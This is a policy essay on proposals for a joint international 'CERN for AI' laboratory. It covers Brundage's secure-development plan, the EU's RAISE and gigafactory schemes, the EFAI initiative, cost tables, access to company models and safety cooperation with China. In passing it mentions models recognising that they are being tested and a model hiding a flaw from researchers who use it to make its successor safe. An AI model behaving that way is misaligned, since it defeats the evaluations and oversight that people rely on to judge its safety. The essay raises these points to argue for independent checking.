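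The agreements with companies are the most delicate part, because researchers who examine a model closely might copy it. Ho and colleagues suggest tying each researcher's access to a level of security clearance, so that most could query a model but only a few could examine its internals.

Chatham House thinks a CERN for AI might be uniquely placed to negotiate such access. It also points out that a treaty would give the laboratory legal immunities and direct government funding, making it better protected from political pressure than a national laboratory. That is an advantage after the White House's intervention over Britain's institute. But if the United States had not signed the treaty, Washington could still ask American companies to withhold their models.

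### A laboratory that builds the most advanced models

Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, starts from the view that everyone will bear the risks of superhuman AI. He therefore thinks that neither a company seeking profit nor a government pursuing its own interests should develop the most dangerous systems. His coalition would work in four steps:

1. Design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
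2. Speed up safety research and agree on a plan for AI that is much more intelligent than people.
3. Build that AI.
4. Distribute "distilled" versions around the world, meaning smaller models trained to imitate the large one.

He calls this the "5-4-5 Plan", because the project would have to reach level 5 for security, level 4 for safety and level 5 for capability, each the top of a different scale. The order matters because if the partners pooled their best methods before securing their data centres, someone would probably steal the results. In practice the steps would overlap, since the partners would test new safety measures at each level of capability.

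The first step is the most detailed. Companies might share a site's electricity and guards while each kept its own chips. Governments would push chipmakers to make strong security features standard, which single companies cannot do while they are all struggling to get enough chips. The project could also divide its technical secrets among different teams so that one leaker could not reveal everything. Government hackers, such as those at the US National Security Agency, might regularly attack the data centres to find weaknesses.

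The goal is to prevent anyone from removing a model without a visible series of decisions involving many people. Brundage does not want the project itself to be secret, because other countries might then see it as an attempt to race ahead. Staff would know who could change the model's behaviour, and whistleblowers could expose false claims by the leadership. He admits that strict division of secrets may make it harder for outsiders to trust the project.

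The main safety benefit would be time to fix problems. Companies in close competition can hardly pause without falling behind, but a project with a very large lead could pause and still stay ahead of a small rival that ignored safety. The lead would come from pooling chips and engineers, so the project would work as intended only if most of the leading developers joined.

Brundage leaves much open, including which countries would take part, what would persuade companies to join, how the partners would share commercial rights, and whether the project would be a government agency or a non-profit organisation. He says he is not sure his plan is the right one. He thinks the lack of a detailed plan that suits companies and governments is the biggest obstacle to support for the whole idea.

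The two laboratories would handle a dangerous discovery differently. If the Safety Project found that a company's model could help design a new pathogen, it could warn the company and perhaps its government. If Brundage's project found the same ability in its own model, it could keep the model inside the data centre. But it would have created that model, and everyone would depend on the judgement of one organisation.

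### Europe's plan to catch up

In July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen made a CERN for AI official policy. She promised a European AI research council that would pool resources much as CERN does. Juijn and colleagues then set out what they thought this would require.

They asked for so much money because Europe had few AI chips. The EU's public supercomputers contained about 32,000, mostly from older generations, while Microsoft reportedly aimed to have 1.8 million by the end of 2024. Juijn and colleagues estimated the gap in computing power at about a hundredfold. They argued that no single European government or company could close it. Physicists had founded CERN for the same kind of reason.

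The laboratory would try several approaches to trustworthy AI at once, because nobody knows which will work. Companies that passed a strict screening could contribute money and build products on the laboratory's research. Participating governments and businesses would share the benefits, and friendly countries outside the EU could join.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* later added a management model from ARPA, the American defence research agency, whose programme managers choose ambitious goals and fund teams to pursue them. Mario Draghi had recommended an agency of this kind in his report on the EU's competitiveness. CERN's scientists could plan one accelerator for a decade, but AI research changes direction much faster, so it would be useful to be able to drop a failing project.

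### What has the European Commission founded?

According to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*, the Commission's answer to von der Leyen's promise is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Commission launched the pilot on 3 November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme (European Commission, *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*, 2025). That is about 0.1% of Horizon Europe's €93.5 billion and roughly one three-hundredth of what Juijn and colleagues wanted. Most of the pilot consists of calls for grant applications.

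*EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science* (Gülen, 2025) reports that researchers will also get access to large data centres worth €600 million, and that €75 million will pay for training. In October 2026 the Commission added three online platforms and a scheme for donating money, software and computing time. Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the first contributors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*.

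In the same announcement, CERN itself was named as Mistral's partner on a physics model called Flare. Marchandon explains in *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* that they will train it on billions of simulated particle collisions. Flare is a tool for physicists and is not a step towards a CERN for AI.

The Commission has described its "AI gigafactories" in similar terms. These are very large data centres that companies, universities and public bodies will share. In February 2025 von der Leyen proposed a €20 billion fund for four of them, each with about 100,000 advanced processors, according to Dagens' *EU goes all in on €200 billion AI drive*. When the Commission opened the competition on 30 July 2026, it planned up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors, according to Anews' *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*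 (2026).

Much of the public money is still uncertain. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* gives the EU's maximum contribution to each project:

| | Phase one | Phase two | Total if all seven go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four smaller projects | €100 million each | €400 million each | €2 billion |
| Up to three larger projects | €200 million each | €800 million each | €3 billion |

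Phase one totals €1 billion, which is all the Commission can commit from its current budget, according to Tiền Phong's *7 siêu nhà máy AI trị giá hơn 30 tỷ euro*. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which governments are still negotiating. National governments would match the EU's share, and both would receive computing time in proportion to what they paid. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, is running the competition with the participating governments. Applications closed on 12 November 2026. The organisers are expected to choose the winners in early 2027, and the first sites may open in mid-2028.

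A third scheme, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, comes closest to building a model. The Commission chose the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, to develop an open model that covers all 24 official EU languages and has more than 400 billion parameters, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. Key4biz's *AI, la strategia Ue per creare un ecosistema digitale “Made in Europa* reports that the prize is up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's public supercomputers for one year. The competition does not create a permanent laboratory.

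### Why critics do not accept the name

Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, accuse the Commission of "playing with words". They list six features of CERN that they consider essential, and the Commission's schemes lack most of them:

- **A treaty between governments.** The Commission created RAISE within an existing EU programme.
- **Independence from industry and single institutions.** Private investors would provide about two-thirds of the money for the gigafactories.
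- **Scientists and government delegates on the same council.** CERN's members each send one of both, while a gigafactory will belong to the consortium that wins the contract.
- **Stable money for decades.** RAISE is a pilot, and most of the EU's share of the gigafactories awaits a new budget.
- **One main site.** RAISE is virtual, and the gigafactories could be in seven or more places.
- **Researchers who visit and return home with new skills.** RAISE comes closest here, because it pays for training and access.

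Hoos and Irgens have an interest in the outcome, because their network has campaigned for a CERN for AI since 2018 and its laboratories would probably benefit from one. But their comparison is mostly fair. The Commission can reasonably reply that it has a different aim, which is a good argument for RAISE but a poor one for calling it a CERN. Maria Cristina Russo, one of the Commission's research directors, wants RAISE to give a biologist in Copenhagen and a climate scientist in Warsaw access to powerful AI, and a network suits that purpose better than a single campus.

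Among the critics, Hoos and Irgens mainly want European control of an important technology, while the Centre for Future Generations puts more emphasis on making AI trustworthy. Safety research is not the main purpose of either RAISE or the gigafactories, so an advocate of the AI Safety Project would find little of it in either.

### A new laboratory from seven governments

On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with the Commission's support. It resembles CERN more than the Commission's own schemes do, although its founders have not emphasised the comparison. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the states plan to combine their computing capacity in a public consortium that other countries can join. The consortium would own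 a non-profit laboratory, which would hire researchers, choose projects and allocate computing time to those projects.

France says the first phase will have more than €1 billion in resources. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have promised €800 million of this over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help. The governments are considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year. That is equivalent to about 11,400 processors running around the clock, roughly a ninth of the number LAION requested in its 2023 petition. The founders have not said which machines they would use or whether enough of those machines could work together on one large experiment.

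EFAI plans to study models of the physical world, new training methods, simulation and tools for science. Libnanews does not list safety among EFAI's priorities. The founders promise open science but also hope to create companies from the results. They have not yet decided who may reuse the laboratory's models or their parameters.

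## Would a joint AI safety laboratory be feasible and useful?

A joint laboratory that only studied safety would be affordable, at roughly €0.5 billion a year, and could be useful if AI companies gave it access to their strongest models. A laboratory that also trained leading models would cost about 20 times as much, and when it opened its models would probably be behind those of the companies it was supposed to match. China and Russia are unlikely to become full members of either laboratory soon, though some of the research would be fairly safe to do with them.

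### How well does AI fit the CERN model?

The table compares both laboratories with the conditions that helped CERN succeed.

| Condition | Safety-only laboratory | Laboratory that trains leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Too costly for one state | No, a large state could pay for it alone | Yes, for most states |
| Little commercial value | Mostly, though some safety methods also improve products | No |
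| A shared research agenda | Partly, since researchers agree more on the problems than on the remedies | Weak, because methods change within months |
| Open results | Yes for most methods, no for dangerous findings | No, at least for the strongest models |
| Trust among members | Enough among allies | Enough among a few close allies at most |

The conditions on cost and commercial value favour different laboratories. States have the strongest financial reason to share the expensive one, but its models would be so valuable that members would probably argue over who owned them, as ITER's members argue over who builds which part. Members of the cheaper laboratory would mostly avoid that argument, but Germany or Britain could fund it alone.

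The case for a shared safety laboratory must therefore rest on something other than cost. Chatham House suggests that companies may undersupply public goods such as benchmarks, auditing tools and datasets for finding harmful bias. If one state funds these alone, other states benefit without contributing. Joint funding would share the expense, and several governments together might get better access to companies' models than one could.

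Safety research can also have commercial value. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. This makes models both safer and better at their tasks. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho and colleagues suggest that a joint laboratory should publish its safety findings, while members jointly own its other valuable inventions or license them cheaply. This would give states another reason to join, but someone would have to decide which results count as safety findings.

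A shared research agenda is harder to find in AI safety than in physics. According to CERN, the four large experiments at its main collider submitted 253 papers in 2025, all based on collisions in that one machine. AI safety has no comparable machine. Juijn and colleagues propose funding between three and ten separate research programmes. One might try to build systems with mathematically proven limits, and another might try to work out what happens inside a model, which is called interpretability research. Chatham House says that some risks appear only when people use a particular product, so a laboratory would miss them.

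Darryl Wright, who compared the two fields in a course project, warned that the CERN analogy could make people wrongly think they know how to build such a body. The table supports his warning, because a safety laboratory would have some of CERN's advantages but would lack the shared need for one enormous machine, which was the main reason CERN's members came together.

### What would it cost?

In 2026 CERN's members and associate members will contribute 1.28 billion Swiss francs, or about $1.6 billion if a franc is worth $1.25. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the same year, roughly 450 times as much, according to the 2026 Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. However, some of that spending is on data centres for cloud customers and for everyday use of the companies' models,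 which a research laboratory would not need.

The next table shows estimated costs over three years. The right-hand column uses the prices and quantities that Juijn and colleagues published for a laboratory meant to compete with leading companies by 2026. The safety-only column applies the same prices to a smaller body, assumed to have 500 staff and 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips.

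| Item and price | Safety-only (€ billion) | Trains leading models (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips, €65,000 each | 0.33 (5,000) | 13.00 (200,000) |
| Network equipment, 43% of the chip price | 0.14 | 5.59 |
| Buildings, power and cooling equipment, €14 million per megawatt | 0.16 (12 MW) | 6.58 (470 MW) |
| Electricity, €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Staff, €500,000 a year on average | 0.75 (500) | 4.50 (3,000) |
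| Administration, maintenance and other running costs | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Total for three years | 1.55 | 31.54 |
| Average per year | 0.52 | 10.51 |

Both columns assume that the laboratory buys its chips and uses them at 80% of capacity, and that cooling and other overheads add 25% to the electricity. The €0.15 billion for the safety laboratory's other running costs is a guess, and strong security could raise it. Juijn and colleagues put the network at €5 billion and electricity at €1.5 billion in their own breakdown. Their stated prices give different figures for both but the same total.

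If CERN's 25 members split the cost as they split CERN's budget, Germany would pay about €106 million a year for the safety laboratory and Estonia €0.9 million. For the larger laboratory, Germany would pay €2.1 billion a year and Estonia €18 million. The members could afford the safety laboratory without much difficulty, since it would cost a little over a third of what they and the associate members already pay for CERN. The larger laboratory would cost more than seven times as much as CERN.

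The EU is struggling to secure up to €10 billion of public money for its gigafactories, so there is little sign that European governments would pay the larger sum, three times that, for one laboratory. Still, the sum is not impossible. Juijn and colleagues compare it to the EU Chips Act and cite other proposals that range from €25 billion to €110 billion.

The estimates also use prices from about 2024, so they are sensitive to changes in the market. If chips and network equipment cost twice as much, the safety laboratory's three-year total would rise from €1.55 billion to about €2 billion. If the larger laboratory needed twice as many chips to be competitive, its total would reach about €58 billion. Members would also soon have to pay to replace the chips, whereas CERN still uses an accelerator from 1959.

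AI hardware has some advantages over a collider. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked for a decade on CERN's Large Hadron Collider, but a data centre consists of standard units, so Chatham House thinks a laboratory could expand much faster. Juijn and colleagues add that if the research failed, the laboratory could rent its chips to companies and universities. This would recover part of the cost, provided the chips were still worth renting.

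Supporters at the Centre for Future Generations argue that the harm to Europe from inaction, in lost business, lost influence and greater risks, could far outweigh the investment. They may be right, but they compare the large laboratory only with doing nothing. Governments could also build the small one, or spend the money on regulators.

A public laboratory that trained models would compete with private companies from its first day. Bucknall and colleagues cite a report that private fusion companies are on track to overtake ITER, and AI companies move much faster than fusion companies. The International Center for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* calls late infrastructure a chronic problem in the EU. A year's delay would waste money and time at a safety laboratory, but it could defeat the purpose of a laboratory that has to lead the field.

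### Access to the strongest models

A safety laboratory would avoid that competition, but would depend on access to companies' strong models. A weak model may not show the behaviour that researchers need to study, such as recognising that it is being tested. A researcher with access to a strong model might copy its parameters. Ho and colleagues point out that a researcher might also train an imitation on the model's answers, or learn enough about its design and training to rebuild it. Companies might therefore refuse access to protect their business.

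The amount of access depends on the research:

| Research | Access it needs | Possible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Developing evaluations and red-teaming methods | The ability to send the model questions and read its answers | A contract or a legal duty |
| Interpretability | The parameters and the design | Older models or open-weight ones |
| Checking a remedy on the newest model | The ability to change or retrain a copy | Supervised work inside the company's own data centre |

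Ho and colleagues propose the arrangements for the first two kinds of research. They would also limit membership, keep sensitive information in separate compartments and review results internally before release. The released results must still include enough detail for other scientists to check the work. If good evaluations need a copy of the model, as Chatham House thinks possible, even routine testing would need secure sites.

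Brundage observes that today's AI data centres are either large but insecure or secure but small. A laboratory with 5,000 superchips could build a small, secure one, but its researchers would usually have to go to the companies that develop the largest models to work on them in a protected setting.

Governments could also require companies by law to give access to their models. Chatham House points to aerospace, where companies must share information to meet safety requirements. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model in some circumstances and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Those experts could come from a joint laboratory. But a European requirement would offer little protection if the US government again asked American companies to withhold their models. Only an American law, or a treaty that the United States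 had joined, would make access dependable.

Researchers in any country can study open-weight models without anyone's permission and repeat one another's experiments on the same files, which suits a laboratory with many members. But these models are less capable than the best closed ones, so a safety measure that works on them may fail on the strongest systems. A sensible laboratory would do most of its early work on open-weight models and use its limited access to closed ones to check the results.

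### Would it take safety researchers from the companies?

Companies benefit from having safety researchers near the people who build the models, because the researchers learn how the systems work and can object to risky decisions. Ho and colleagues worry that a large public project would draw these researchers away. If a company with 40 safety researchers lost ten to the laboratory, the public would gain their expertise, but their knowledge of the company's systems would soon be out of date, and the company would have fewer people to argue for a delay.

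Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments, where a researcher works for both a company and the laboratory, or advises the laboratory part-time. They think the problem may shrink once companies treat safety as a normal part of their work, separate from research. But dual appointments would create a conflict of interest, because a researcher paid by one company should not evaluate its rivals' models or see their secrets. The laboratory could have these researchers work on general methods and leave evaluations of particular models to its permanent staff.

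The opposite problem could also arise, with too few researchers willing to leave their current jobs. Juijn and colleagues say that companies such as Google DeepMind have offered leading researchers millions of dollars in shares. A public laboratory could not match that, even with the generous average of €500,000 a year in the table. The International Center for Future Generations recommends following the British and American safety institutes, which hired the well-known researchers Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano partly because others would want to work with them.

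Chatham House warns that a public body may be less attractive to researchers if its staff see the most capable models late. Early access would help a laboratory recruit good researchers, who would in turn strengthen its case for access. Because a new laboratory would have neither, the start is likely to be the hardest part.

### What could rivals study together?

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental explosion, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. The best subjects for cooperation on AI are likewise those where both sides want to prevent the same accidents and can share safety methods without revealing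 much about their systems.

American and Chinese scientists already work together. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, although most American papers have no foreign author. Closer ties have also strengthened China's industry. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and its first head later founded the AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a major advance in machine learning. Everyone benefited from the discovery, but it shows why officials who want to preserve a lead distrust even research that looks harmless.

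Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of cooperating on each possible subject. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information such as weaknesses in a power grid, or let a partner do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They conclude that research on verification and on common protocols is easier to share than infrastructure or evaluations.

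The table applies these questions to more specific types of work. Bucknall and colleagues discuss every type listed except interpretability. The last column is a judgement based on their analysis.

| Work | Main danger | Share it with a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Devices and methods for verification | A hidden back door, or knowledge of how the other side's hardware works | Yes, if both can inspect the design |
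| Definitions of incidents and outlines for safety policies | Very little, because they record what both sides already know | Yes |
| General standards for protecting model weights | Discussion may reveal existing weaknesses | Yes, without details of any company's defences |
| Tests for false or biased answers | Little | Yes |
| Ways to bring out a model's full ability during a test | The rival can use them to improve its own models | Only with allies |
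| Tests for help with hacking or biological weapons | They contain sensitive knowledge and give a developer a target to aim at | Only with a few trusted institutes |
| Interpretability | Better understanding of a model may help to improve it | Yes for work on open-weight models, otherwise only with allies |

Evaluation methods can easily become capability research. For example, researchers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step". Evaluators need such prompts because a test without them may underestimate a dangerous model, but developers have since built the same instruction into some of their products.

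If Chinese and American engineers design a verification device together, either team could add a flaw that later lets its government cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a fault. Agreed limits on measurement would also help, like those in the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory but limited the resolution of their sensors.

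These findings are not enough to justify a laboratory that includes China. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which each side works separately towards an agreed aim, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Common protocols need only coordination, so officials and standards experts could agree on them without a joint laboratory. Collaboration is more useful for verification, because each side is more likely to trust a device that it helped to design.

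A shared computing cluster would be riskier. Members could watch how the others used it, which would make it hard for one to gain a large secret advantage, and they could test verification methods on it. But a member could also train harmful systems on the chips or tamper with the software, and American export controls would probably stop China from using the chips fully. Rivals could start with a small workshop for verification devices, which would need few advanced chips.

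### Is the laboratory a distraction?

Some critics think governments should not build any version of a CERN for AI now. They would prefer a treaty that sets red lines, followed by an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. They argue that companies already know many useful precautions but face too little pressure to adopt them, so the main obstacle is enforcement and more research would not change much. They also argue that political will is scarce, and that a scientific project would let leaders look active without telling companies to stop anything.

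Critics object to each type of laboratory. They argue that merging all the leading developers and pausing development might make AI much safer, but that the companies would not agree to it. A new public developer would lag behind the others and add one more competitor. A research institute without legal powers would not change companies' incentives.

Considerable evidence supports the premise about enforcement. Companies can ignore the Hiroshima Code, and the network of safety institutes cannot delay a release. Another evaluation method would not change either fact. But some red lines cannot be enforced without more research. A ban on models that help to make biological weapons needs a test that both sides accept, and a limit on training needs better ways to find hidden chips.

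The proposed inspectorate would also have limits. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage uses the Iranian case to argue that such an agency would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, uses the histories of the IAEA and the body that monitors the ban on chemical weapons to show the model's strengths and weaknesses. Steven Koonin (2026) of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, thinks enforcement would be fundamentally different from earlier controls on technology with civilian and military uses because verification is difficult. If he is right, an inspectorate may need a research programme more than its supporters admit.

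The premise about political will is harder to test. Ministers have limited time, and negotiating a laboratory's site and budget could take up a year of it. But science ministries could run joint projects while foreign ministries negotiated a treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treats an inspectorate, a treaty and a joint project among allies as parts of one system that governments could build over years or decades. This answers the objection that governments must choose between a joint project and a treaty, though anyone who expects a catastrophe within a few years will find the timetable much too slow.

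The protection of the ozone layer supports the critics' view that political agreement should come before an institution. Governments signed a general convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987, then tightened the limits as experts reviewed the evidence. Critics more often cite nuclear weapons, which are a weaker example because the IAEA is 13 years older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

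The objection that a joint laboratory would be a distraction is convincing if the laboratory trains leading models, because it would absorb a great deal of money and attention before it made anyone safer. The objection is much weaker for a small laboratory that works on tests and verification, because an inspectorate would need both. Governments could reduce the remaining risk by not treating the laboratory's existence as a reason to postpone rules.

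### When AI does the research

AI systems now do some of the research that a joint laboratory would hire people to do. In a 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, the figure covers more than safety research, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

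Independent evidence is more mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. For now, agents seem better at running experiments than at judging the value of the results.

This weakens the case for a laboratory that competes with companies by hiring many people. Staff make up almost half the cost of the safety-only version. If agents could replace 200 of its 500 posts, the savings would pay for about 2,300 more superchips, including their buildings and electricity, and increase its computing power by nearly half. But the companies would own the best agents, and they can also use models they have not released. The laboratory would need the companies' models as research tools as well as objects of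 study, so it would depend on them more.

The case for an independent checker is stronger when a company uses its own model to study how to keep its next model safe, because the company may repeat the first model's mistakes or miss a flaw that the first model has hidden. Outside researchers could repeat a sample of the work with different models, including open-weight ones, and check whether the results change. This would need experienced staff and reliable access, but far fewer people than original research on the same scale.

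Faster research also makes a slow start a bigger problem. CERN took almost five years to go from its first public proposal to a treaty in force. Claude's reported share of Anthropic's research rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. If a joint laboratory took five years to negotiate, the problems it was founded to study might have changed by then.

### From joint projects to a treaty body

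Governments could avoid much of that delay by starting before they have a treaty, as CERN's founders did with a cheap provisional council. Working in small stages would also let them settle as they go some of the details that Brundage says his own, larger plan lacks.

| Stage | What governments do | Rough cost | What has to be true first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Joint projects | Existing institutes build shared testing software, agree on what counts as an incident and try out verification devices | Part of existing budgets | The institutes can publish their methods, and Washington does not object |
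| 2. Provisional laboratory | They lend it 100 staff and rent 500 superchips for work on open-weight and older models | About €75 million a year | Institutes already use what the joint projects produced |
| 3. Permanent safety laboratory | They fund 500 staff and 5,000 superchips, and secure access to new models | About €0.5 billion a year | At least two leading developers have given access, and hired attackers have failed to steal a model |
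| 4. Treaty body | They give it a guaranteed budget, legal immunities and a council with fixed voting rules | More, depending on its tasks | Regulators act on its findings, and the United States joins or requires its companies to cooperate |

The cost estimate for the provisional laboratory uses the same prices as before, so commercial rents could raise it. Even if the cost doubled, ten countries would pay an average of €15 million a year each. A government that doubts the whole idea would therefore risk little, and could leave after two or three years with better tests and trained staff.

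The most important decision is whether to make the laboratory permanent, because spending would then become substantial and researchers would begin to handle models that someone might want to steal. If developers still refused access to their models at that point, members should keep the laboratory small and work on open-weight models, since a larger budget would not secure access.

Membership could also widen gradually. Ho and colleagues expect the American and British governments, leading companies and civil society groups to start such a project. They think it would later need broad membership for its results to influence developers around the world. American participation looks doubtful at present, given Washington's objections to France's plan for a testing group. Britain, Canada, France, Japan and others could begin without the United States, but they would find it hard to go beyond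 the provisional stage.

China could take part in verification work before joining any international body. A treaty body might have one division that examined companies' models under strict security and another that designed monitoring devices openly. Chinese engineers could work in the second division without access to the first. This would be worthwhile only if the Chinese and US governments both wanted an agreement that needed verification and exempted the second division's equipment from their export controls.
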